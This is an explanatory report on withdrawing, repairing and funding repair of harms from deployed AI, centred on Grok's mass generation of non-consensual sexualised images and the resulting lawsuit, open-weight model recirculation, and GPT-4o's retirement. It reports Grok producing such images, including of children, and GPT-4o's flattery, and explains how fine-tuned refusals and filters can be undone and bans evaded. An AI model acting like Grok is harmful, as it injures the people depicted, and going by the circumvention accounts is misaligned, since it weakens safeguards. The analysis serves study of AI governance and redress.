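# Why harms from deployed AI are hard to reverse, and how their repair could be funded

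## What does it mean to reverse a harm, and who could pay for it?

An AI system is deployed once people outside the company that built it can use it. It can then cause harm. For example, a chatbot can give someone dangerous advice, a hiring tool can reject qualified applicants, and an image generator can produce a fake photograph of a real person. A company that runs a system on its own servers can usually change it or shut it down, but repairing the harm already done is separate work that somebody has to pay for. Lawyers and economists know this problem from polluted land, unsafe drugs and faulty products. With AI, the injured person may never have used the product, and several parties may have contributed to the injury. The developer trains the AI model, the deployer puts it to use in a product or service, and a user types the request. One company can be both developer and deployer.

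### The Grok images

On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched an image feature for its chatbot Grok. Users of the social network X, which belongs to the same corporate group, could ask Grok in a public post to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok posted the result. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Reporters for The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women (*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The two figures don't conflict, because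 they cover different periods and different groups of people. Numbers like these are unusual in this field. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call such imagery a well-documented harm but add that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

xAI restricted the feature in steps. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying users, and on 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a timeline that comes from Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Part of the restriction depended on local law: in the company's statement, as DW quoted it, the block on generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". It also leaked. Reuters found in early February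 that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users warned that the people shown did not consent, as its reporter recalls in Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

The images included some of Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament who had criticised the practice. Users began asking Grok for sexualised pictures of her around 11 January, two days after xAI had limited the tool to paying users, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). One result was a video, made from a television interview she had given, that showed men assaulting her. Asato says in Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) that she and others reported the material, but that X repeatedly rejected the complaints and removed it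 only after a lawyer contacted the company. In June she sued xAI at the High Court in London. The company, since renamed SpaceXSI, denies liability, and no court has yet ruled on her allegations.

### Withdrawal, repair and compensation

Asato wants xAI to install "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot make images of her, and to delete every copy of the images that exist. She also wants damages. These are three separate requests, though people often treat them as one when they talk about undoing a harm. Withdrawal means taking a system, or one of its features, out of use so that it does no further harm. Repair, or remediation, means restoring what the system damaged, here by removing the images. Compensation is money for the person harmed, whether or not anyone repairs the damage.

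Any of them can happen without the others. xAI made a partial withdrawal in January, but images already posted stayed up. A judge could award Asato a large sum while strangers kept sharing the video. Even if every copy were deleted, she would still have lived through the months before. "Once the damage is done, the damage is done," she said when she announced the claim, in ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). She also compared Grok to a faulty car. Recalling a car to fix a fault doesn't help someone it has already injured.

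The two sides also disagree about what needs repair. Claims Journal reports that xAI removed the images that broke its terms, including the assault video, and left others online. xAI's lawyers argue that Asato can have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the remaining images because a sensible viewer would see them as invented and implausible. That would mean the repair is finished. Asato believes it has barely begun, because she did not consent to the images and is wronged by them even if viewers don't believe they are real.

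Prevention is spending that makes a harm less likely or smaller before it happens, such as testing an image tool before launch or training it to refuse certain requests. Mitigation is spending that reduces the continuing effects of a harm that has already happened. Remediation is the part of mitigation that restores what was damaged. Taking down a fake image is remediation. Counselling the person in it is mitigation but not remediation, because the image stays up. Withdrawing Grok's editing feature was prevention for women whose photographs had not yet been altered. It could also stop new images of Asato, but it could not remove the existing ones.

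How much a society should rely on prevention depends partly on how well the later tasks work. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, argue that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard or impossible to reverse, and give the example of an election that voters cannot hold again. But someone has to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and a rule based on a bad prediction will block harmless things too. Waiting and responding lets lawmakers learn from real cases, but only after people in those cases have been harmed. The response can also be slow. Grok's feature ran for 16 days before the January announcement. The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reported at the end of July, more than six months later, that the court had not set a hearing date.

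### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversibility is the degree to which a deployment or its effects are impossible or costly to undo. Few harms are completely reversible or completely irreversible, so it is more useful to ask what reversal would cost, how long it would take and how complete it would be.

CCDH's sample gives a rough indication of how much of the harm had been undone. The group examined 20,000 of Grok's images and identified 101 sexualised images of children. Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January, the day after the announced restriction. At most 71 percent of the damage had therefore been undone by that date. The true share is probably lower, because Engadget reports that images stayed reachable at their direct web addresses after the posts containing them were gone, and the count of posts excludes any copies people saved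 elsewhere.

Lucie Audibert, a solicitor at AWO, the law firm that represents Asato, gives the best evidence on the time and cost of removal. In June, AWO opened a takedown service for people with manipulated images of themselves online, and it soon received a substantial number of inquiries. In Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case*, Audibert says that X either never removed much of the content victims reported or took a very long time to remove it. She says removal goes better once lawyers write, though it often takes several rounds of letters to get everything taken down. She has a client to represent and a service to promote, but her account agrees with Asato's.

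If she is right, the reversibility of a harm depends partly on who is trying to reverse it. An image that was close to permanent for a person with a complaint form was largely removable for a person with a solicitor. More money buys a faster and fuller repair, but only up to a point. Deleting a file from the company's own server is cheap, while tracing the last copy on a stranger's phone may be impossible at any price. Somewhere between these two cases, removing each further copy starts to cost more than it seems worth. Physical injury can be past that point from the start. No payment can repair a death, so compensation is the only one of the later tasks left.

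### Who could pay

Asato was not a party to any bargain between xAI and the people who used Grok. The users got their pictures, the company got traffic and subscriptions, and the subscription price did not account for the harm the pictures did to her. Economists use the term externality for a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. The people harmed bear that cost until a rule shifts it to someone else.

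The developer is the obvious candidate to pay, because it decides how the model behaves. Asato's lawyers base their case on this. They allege that xAI told Grok, in its standing instructions, that there were no restrictions on adult sexual content and that it should "assume good intent", and her solicitor Ravi Naik told reporters that such design decisions "should carry legal consequences", according to The Next Web. The deployer is the next candidate, since it chooses where the model runs, who may use it and how quickly to answer complaints. In this case the developer and deployer belong to the same corporate group, which makes the question easier than usual. If an unrelated company had built an app on xAI's model, each company could have blamed the other.

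xAI points to the user. Its defence includes the argument that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that Grok rewrote people's requests and added graphic details of its own. In July xAI went further and sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, a case that Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, sets beside the suits that blame the company. Users who ask for such images do bear blame, and in Britain they now commit a crime. As a source of money they are poor prospects. Thousands of people may each have made one image, many of them under false names, and few could pay for a worldwide clean-up.

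An insurer can pay in place of any of these parties. It collects premiums from many firms in advance and covers the losses of the few that cause harm, which spreads the cost across everyone who bought a policy. An industry can also pay as a group through a fee or levy, whichever member did the damage. Britain already charges platforms a fee of this kind, though it funds supervision rather than repair. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content, the regulator Ofcom recovers the running costs of its online safety work from providers with revenue above a threshold, as it explains in its policy *Statement* (2025) on fees and penalties. Taxpayers cover police, courts and public support for victims, and a government can decide to use taxes for repair too.

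When no rule assigns the cost of a harm to anyone else, the victim bears it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that under a system that responds after the fact, victims first suffer the harm and then have to seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. People who cannot afford a lawyer, or whose individual loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, may get nothing. Computer Weekly reported that no victim of Grok's fake images had yet received redress. Audibert points out that the Online Safety Act gives individuals no private right to sue over a breach.

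Whoever pays for a repair may not ultimately bear the cost. Developers usually pass the cost of complying with safety rules on to their customers through prices, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Insurers pass on the cost of expected claims through premiums.

### Deterring and funding

A payment can deter future harm by making careless conduct expensive, and it can fund repair of past harm or compensation for its victims, but it may do one without the other, or neither. Deterrence depends on how much a firm expects to lose and whether its own behaviour changes that amount. Whether the payment funds repair or compensation depends on where the money goes.

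Suppose a company faces a 10 percent chance of a £50 million fine over an image tool, and a £2 million filter would cut that chance to 2 percent. The filter lowers the expected fine from £5 million to £1 million. That £4 million saving exceeds the filter's price, so a company that cares only about profit will install it, no matter who receives the money from the fine.

British law comes close to this pure case. Ofcom can fine a platform up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. *Part 11 Supplementary and general* of the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to pay the penalties it collects into the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account. In *Internet*, a written answer to Parliament, technology minister Narayan (2026) said that the government may choose to spend some of the money on services for victims, but that fines exist to drive compliance and are too unpredictable to fund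 such services or compensate anyone. A large fine on X over the Grok images might therefore make other companies more careful without removing any of the existing images.

Even the deterrent fails if the regulator cannot collect its fines. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, warns that recovering payment from overseas sites with no assets in Britain can be particularly difficult. In the example above, if only one fine in four is paid, the filter saves the company £1 million but costs £2 million, so the company does not use it.

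A levy of 1 percent on the sales of every company that offers an image tool could replace the fine. A firm with sales of £500 million would owe £5 million whether or not it had the filter, so the levy would give it no reason to buy one unless the rate depended on the firm's own record. But the £5 million would come in every year and could fund a takedown service open to anyone, including people hurt by a firm that has since closed. Careful firms would pay the full levy, even though the competitor that did the damage may contribute little or nothing.

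Court-awarded damages are supposed to compensate the victim and deter other developers. Curl and Rozenshtein likewise describe liability as a response to harm that also prevents it. But only people who sue and win receive damages, and they can spend the money on something other than removing images. If the judge grants the order that Asato seeks, xAI will have to delete the copies and change Grok at its own expense, so it will fund the repair directly rather than by paying a victim.

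## Why is a deployed AI system hard to withdraw?

Withdrawal looks like the easiest of Jess Asato's three requests because xAI runs Grok on its own servers and can change it for every user at once. The company's restrictions on Grok's image feature still came late and left gaps. Withdrawal is harder for a company with less control over its model or more customers relying on it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

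A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. The owner of a hosted model keeps the file on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, so the owner can switch the model off for everybody. Anyone can download the file of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so no one can switch it off for everybody. Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are public, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies, and the developer can't make people install a later fix.

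Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator from 2022, remained available after its publisher withdrew it. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. In August 2024 Runway, the New York company that had published it, deleted it from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. Days earlier, a Berkeley researcher had asked Runway why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Other people put the file back, and one copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, carries a note describing it as an archival re-upload of the version Runway took down. When Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) later checked the site for *Deepfakes on Demand*, the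 model had more than 3 million downloads a month. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, so downloads don't measure the number of users, but the model was plainly still in circulation.

Adapters, smaller files built on top of such models, are just as hard to remove. An adapter can let an image generator draw one particular person, and a user can train one with as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 public models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, another model-sharing site. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times, and of about 2,000 examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and it deleted at least 50,000 of them.

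Civitai's users worked together to copy banned models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", and built a separate website where anyone could look up a deleted model's new address. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the banned models this way. That is roughly a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted, on one site within about two months, and it excludes any copies people kept on their own drives.

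The ban still did some good. Bengio and colleagues describe removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual users, though not to determined ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that such obstacles reduce harm even when they can't prevent it, because most people who misuse these models rely on a small number of developers and sharing sites. Someone who wanted a deleted model of a classmate could make another in 15 minutes, but only with a suitable base model and some idea of how to do it. For open-weight models, then, withdrawal means making copies harder to find and use, which the sites can do cheaply but have to keep doing.

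Kamachee and colleagues also describe two releases from 2022 that come close to a natural experiment. In April, OpenAI launched the image generator DALL-E 2 as a hosted service. It filtered requests and results, suspended suspicious accounts and kept changing the system as problems appeared. In August, Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion as a download, with a licence it could not enforce and a filter that users could easily disable. The researchers know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make fake intimate images of particular people, while versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. Hosting let OpenAI correct its mistakes after launch, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI had also filtered explicit images out of the training data more thoroughly.

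### Dependence and the retirement of GPT-4o

An AI system can be hard to withdraw even when its developer controls the only copy. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, the company introduced GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. Paying customers objected, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

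The second attempt went more slowly. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and removed it from ordinary use in ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it in chatbots they had configured themselves until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. For companies whose own software sends requests to GPT-4o, OpenAI lists a shutdown date of 14 January 2027. If it keeps to that date, the last removal will come 17 months after the first attempt.

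Customers gave two kinds of reason for wanting GPT-4o back. Some had built their work around it, learning its quirks, writing prompts to suit it and designing procedures that relied on its style of answer. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a post in which one customer told OpenAI that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Others were attached to it as a companion, and 402 of the 1,482 posts in that study (27 percent) expressed this attachment. The sample can't show how common either motive was among all users, because people content with GPT-5 had little reason to post about a campaign to save GPT-4o.

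Withdrawing an AI model imposes switching costs, which economists define as the money, time and lost quality involved in moving from one product to another. OpenAI advises software companies to run typical requests through both the old and the new model and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. Every customer has to repeat that work. The day after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, a developer asked on a Microsoft forum whether GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version that Microsoft also hosts, would disappear too. The developer needed to switch "before my prod goes down", meaning before the live product stopped working (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable, but it gave three months' notice for the January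 shutdown.

Users' attachment to an AI system can also make it hard to withdraw. Wu notes that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to produce "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". The reliance that the company regarded as harmful was therefore also a reason for users to resist the replacement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) concludes that regulators may have only a limited period in which to control such a model before too many people are attached to it. GPT-4o's later retirement suggests that they can get another opportunity. OpenAI (2026) said that by January only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and that it had made the newer models warmer and more customisable in response to the complaints.

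That figure represents 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it measures demand after OpenAI had spent almost six months steering people elsewhere. It shows that a company can reduce dependence on a model before withdrawing it by changing the default, improving the substitute and waiting, though any harm continues in the meantime. Some users never accepted the substitute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people who were making their own replacements before the February deadline.

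### When the alternative has fallen behind

A deployed system can be hard to withdraw when a whole industry depends on its design and the rival design that could replace it has had no investment for years. Nuclear power is the standard example. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the reaction, while the rival heavy-water reactors use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen. The economist Robin Cowan described in 1990 how the light-water design won, and *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) retells the story as a warning about AI.

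Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the United States chose light water for its nuclear submarines, and private companies that wanted to build civilian power stations invested in the design that the navy's programme had already advanced. Each improvement made light water a better choice for the next buyer, while other designs did not improve. By the time the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made safety a major political issue, light-water reactors were almost everywhere, though Canada had stayed with heavy water. Gans writes that safety concerns then stopped new nuclear construction altogether; utilities did not switch to heavy water.

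Gans's model of two competing technologies, A and B, gives a way to measure the cost of being stuck. Industries differ in which technology suits them, ranging evenly from those best suited to A to those best suited to B. Each industry picks whichever gives it more output. If Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>B</sub> stand for the quality of the two technologies, the share of industries that choose A is

Q<sub>A</sub> / (Q<sub>A</sub> + Q<sub>B</sub>).

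When technologies A and B are equally good, half of the industries in the model use each. If a government then finds that A is harmful and bans it, total output falls by a third, because half of the industries must switch to a technology that suits them less. If A is twice as good as B because researchers concentrated on it, two-thirds of industries use A, and the same ban cuts output by 57 percent. If nobody ever developed B, a ban eliminates all output. Firms in the model can switch for free, but real firms would also have to pay for the kind of testing and rebuilding that GPT-4o's customers faced.

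The comparison with reactors is weaker for individual models, which are replaced quickly. A power station runs for decades, but OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. Even among image generators, where thousands of add-ons tie users to older models, many people switched when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a stronger open-weight model, in August 2024. Lock-in is more plausible for the approach that most companies share, which is to train very large models on data from the internet. If all such models turned out to share a serious fault, replacing one with another would not remove it, and no company could supply a mature alternative on its own. Governments could fund research into an alternative, but they would have to start before they knew whether they needed it.

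### People who gain from keeping it

Withdrawing an AI system also takes income away from the people who profit from it. Wu cites estimates by the data firm Appfigures that net revenue from ChatGPT's mobile app rose 22 percent on the day GPT-4o was announced and reached $20.3 million that month, then a record. When OpenAI restored the model in 2025, it said it was responding to a group of Plus and Pro subscribers, who could threaten to cancel their paid plans. People harmed by an AI system they never used have no subscription to cancel, so commercial pressure tends to come from users who want to keep the system.

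According to Hawkins and colleagues, many of the deepfake models already broke the rules of the sites that hosted them, but the sites had left them up. Civitai, one of these sites, changed course when payment companies objected because they did not want their names connected with the material. Those companies could cut off the site's income, which the women in the images could not do.

Governments can also have an interest in keeping a technology in use. The American navy's choice of reactor for its submarines shaped civilian electricity for decades. Bengio and colleagues point out that open-weight models let poorer regions adapt AI to their own languages and needs without paying hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model. A country that had built public services on such a model would have good reason to oppose its withdrawal, even if the people it harmed lived elsewhere, though this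 is an inference. There is direct evidence that customers can reverse a withdrawal, but the evidence about investors and governments comes mostly from older technologies.

Regulators succeeded with some of those technologies. Leaded petrol damaged people's health, and chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, damaged the ozone layer. Both had large industries behind them. Gans recounts that governments forced a switch to substitutes that cost more at the time, and that regulation encouraged research that improved them. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article from the same year, he contrasts this with social media, where he sees no simple regulatory remedy for harm to children because the platforms are everywhere. Petrol could still run a car without lead, but it is less obvious what regulators would have to remove from a social network to make it safe, and some AI products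 may pose the same problem.

### Repairing the model instead

An owner that does not want to withdraw a model can try to remove the fault and keep the rest. The quickest method is a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. A filter leaves the model's capabilities unchanged, so it works only while the owner controls the software around the model. Stable Diffusion's filter did little because users could run the software themselves and turn the filter off.

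Further training, known as fine-tuning, changes the model itself. A developer can show it thousands of dangerous requests paired with refusals until it learns to refuse. But a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A small amount of new training can bring those abilities back.

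The thorough method is to delete the harmful data and retrain the model from scratch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Cleaning up the data alone doesn't fix models already trained on it. Developers used LAION, an index of online images, to train Stable Diffusion and other generators. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that the index contained links to child sexual abuse images. The organisation behind it took the index offline immediately and released a clean version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the new index and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the old one.

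To avoid the expense of retraining a model, engineers can try machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model's weights so that it behaves as though it had never seen particular data. A tester can check the result by asking about the deleted material, but a model may give no useful answer and still contain the information. A stricter test is to train the model briefly on related examples and see how fast the old ability returns. If it returns much faster than a model that had never seen the data could learn it, the unlearning only hid the ability.

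Defences that developers add after training do badly on this harder test. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered harmful material out of the data before training began, so that the model had no harmful knowledge to revive. Bengio and colleagues report that this kind of filtering can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added later, although it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Developers can still filter the data for a model they have not yet trained, but it is too late to use this more effective method on a model already in use.

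An imperfect repair is more useful on a hosted model than on one people can download. Outsiders can't retrain a hosted model unless its owner lets them, and the owner can add filters to catch what the unlearning missed. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can undo the repair or keep using the unrepaired version. OpenAI applied some of these protections to the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that even hostile retraining did not push them past its thresholds for dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues caution that such safeguards are hard to evaluate and that nobody knows how well they will hold up against real attackers.

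### What a hosted service can change in a day

Hosted AI is in some ways much easier to correct than a physical product. A carmaker that finds a fault has to trace the owners and persuade them to visit a garage. A drug company can recall pills from pharmacies, but not from patients who have already taken them. The owner of a hosted model can make one change, and every user's next request goes to the corrected version, even if the user never knew anything was wrong. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. By that September, Wu notes, ChatGPT could also move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

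A quick withdrawal may not last, because a company that can remove a model overnight can restore it just as quickly, as happened when GPT-4o returned within 24 hours. A company may also choose not to act even when it has the technical ability. xAI could have switched off Grok's image editing on the first day. What the company was willing to give up explains its 16-day delay and the limits on its restrictions better than any difficulty in changing the software.

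If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the model becomes as hard to recall as an open-weight one. The stolen model may also be more capable than open-weight ones and have its safeguards removed. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft by December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can keep the model easier to withdraw until then by releasing it in stages. The developer gives access to progressively larger groups and looks for faults before anyone can download the weights. Gans similarly argues for small experiments with AI while it is still possible to limit the damage. However, each stage delays the benefits for people waiting to use the model, and a fault that appears only among millions of users may not appear in a trial with thousands.

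## Why does damage last after the system is gone?

How long a harm lasts after a company withdraws an AI system depends on what people lost. Deaths, such as those several families have blamed on companion chatbots in lawsuits, cannot be undone. The harms from intimate images, lost jobs, weakened skills and unreliable information can be partly repaired, at very different costs.

### Images that keep appearing

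xAI's January restrictions did not stop Grok from making new sexualised images. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. In 50,041 of them Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 likely cases of sexualised images of real people. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 percent of the image conversations. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some of those images may have been consensual. Without them the share is 2.94 percent.

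The count is approximate because only one person did the final review, to spare others from seeing the material, and reviewers who checked a smaller sample sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate. It also can't be compared with the New York Times's earlier estimate to measure how much the restrictions achieved. The Times estimated that 41 percent of Grok's posts in early January were sexualised images of women, but it counted all such images, while Fontana and colleagues counted only images generated after a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person.

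The requests suggest why the restrictions only partly worked. The New York Times found that after the January changes, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the later sample, only 5.2 percent of confirmed cases involved a swap into swimwear, while 54.1 percent involved a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. Other users had Grok open a button or make a dress transparent, and 75 percent of the conversations combined two or more types of edit. A filter that judges each request separately can miss their combined effect. Suspending the most active accounts might have helped more and taken little effort, because 170 repeat users accounted for 56 percent of the cases, though some would presumably have opened new accounts.

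To make and share a fake intimate image, someone used to have to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok does all of this in a public reply, so the image is already circulating when the victim first sees it. In June, WIRED reporters still found dozens of non-consensual sexual images and videos on public Grok.com links, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

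### Taking images down

A platform can remove an image quickly if it has a reason to. An audit led by Qiwei Li, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), tested X with 50 AI-generated nude images. The researchers reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed every image reported for copyright within 25 hours but none of the others within three weeks.

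The most likely explanation is that American copyright law can make a platform liable for damages if it ignores a valid notice, while at the time no federal law imposed a similar duty for intimate images. Many victims can't file a copyright notice because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the person who took it. X's complaints system is still under scrutiny in Britain, where Ofcom's investigation of the company reached its decision stage in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

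In the United States, the Take It Down Act now also requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026 and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). If each ignored report counted as one violation, X could have faced about $1.3 million in penalties for failing to act on the 25 nudity reports in the audit. But a cropped or mirrored copy is arguably not identical, so the victim may have to find and report it separately.

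Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, run by the charity SWGfL, has the best figures on what steady removal work can achieve. Its staff reported 20,841 images for people who contacted it in 2025 and another 4,165 from older cases. More than 94 percent have come down, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. Even at that rate, someone with several images online may not get them all removed. The women whose images the helpline reported had about 11 each. If every image had a separate 6 percent chance of staying up, about half of these women would still have at least one online. The true share is probably lower, since the failures tend to cluster on sites that refuse all requests.

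A single remaining image can keep the harm going, because the victim doesn't know who is viewing or saving it. In 2025, 225 of the helpline's clients said an existing mental health condition had worsened, and 36 reported disruption at work. Extra money could pay for more caseworkers, which would matter after an episode like Grok's, because reporting 1.8 million images at the helpline's 2025 pace would take 72 years. But caseworkers can do little about platforms that refuse to cooperate, most of them overseas, or about private channels such as email and direct messages, which made up 19.6 percent of the places where clients' images had spread. They also can't report images nobody has told them about. The helpline received only 63 reports of shared synthetic images in 2025, and Mortimer believes the real number is much higher because victims often don't know the images exist.

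### Recognising a known image

Hash matching spares victims from reporting every copy. Software converts an image into a string of digits called a hash, and a platform compares the hash of each new upload with a list of known ones. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records the broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized or compressed copy gets almost the same hash. PDQ, a perceptual method that Facebook released in 2019, produces a hash of 256 ones and zeros. A platform can treat two images as the same if no more than about 30 of these digits differ.

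The victim doesn't have to send the image to anyone. At Take It Down, an American service that shares its name with the later law, the victim's own device calculates the hash and sends only the hash, and partner platforms check new uploads against it (*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, 2024). SWGfL runs a similar database, StopNCII.org, which also accepts hashes of AI-generated images.

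In Britain, Ofcom has expected certain platforms to use hash matching, or something equally effective, since 30 September 2026. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were installing StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from Britain. Blocking keeps the images from most British viewers but leaves them online for everyone else.

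Hash matching works only on images that somebody has already identified, so it could not have blocked Grok's pictures when they first appeared. Heavy cropping can change an image's fingerprint enough to avoid a match, and a user who runs the generator again gets a different picture. Platforms also can't easily check encrypted messages, and Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* required matching only "where technically feasible". British companies can block access to child abuse imagery that an overseas site refuses to remove, but Mortimer notes that intimate images of adults lack the legal status needed for this. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 sets up a register of confirmed images and an evaluation of how best to remove them.

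Even closing a major site may not reduce the total supply of deepfake pornography. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos, lost a service provider and shut down in May 2025, a week after the Take It Down Act passed the House of Representatives. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used trends in other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate how much deepfake activity it would have had without the closure and the new law. Actual activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites.

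Better image generators may have caused some of the increase, since they would affect deepfakes more than other pornography. On one site, the increase began before the closure. The data end eight months before the 48-hour rule took effect, so the study can't show whether enforcement works. It is still evidence against counting one site's closure as a repair. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that forum members knew the American law covered platforms and people who share images, but didn't cover people who request them or teach others how to make them.

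### Lost work

If an employer replaces a worker with software and later abandons the software, the worker doesn't automatically get the job back. The standard evidence on displaced workers is older than modern AI. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow people who left a firm during a mass layoff after at least six years there. Years later they were still earning about 25 percent less than if they had stayed. Most had found other work, but they were no longer paid for the seniority and firm-specific knowledge they had built up in their old jobs.

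Retraining can recover some of that money. The American programme Trade Adjustment Assistance offered training and income support to workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others, so approval depended partly on luck. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used this variation to compare otherwise similar workers. Those who received training earned about $50,000 more in total over the following ten years. The annual advantage shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year.

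The two studies give a rough idea of how much lost income retraining can recover. A worker whose $50,000 annual income fell by 25 percent would lose $125,000 over ten years, so a $50,000 gain from retraining would cover 40 percent of the loss. The studies cover different workers in different decades, and someone who retrains well may recover more. Direct payments could replace the rest of the income but could not restore the career the worker would have had.

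So far, the measured effect of AI on employment is small overall and possibly large for some young workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any occupation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

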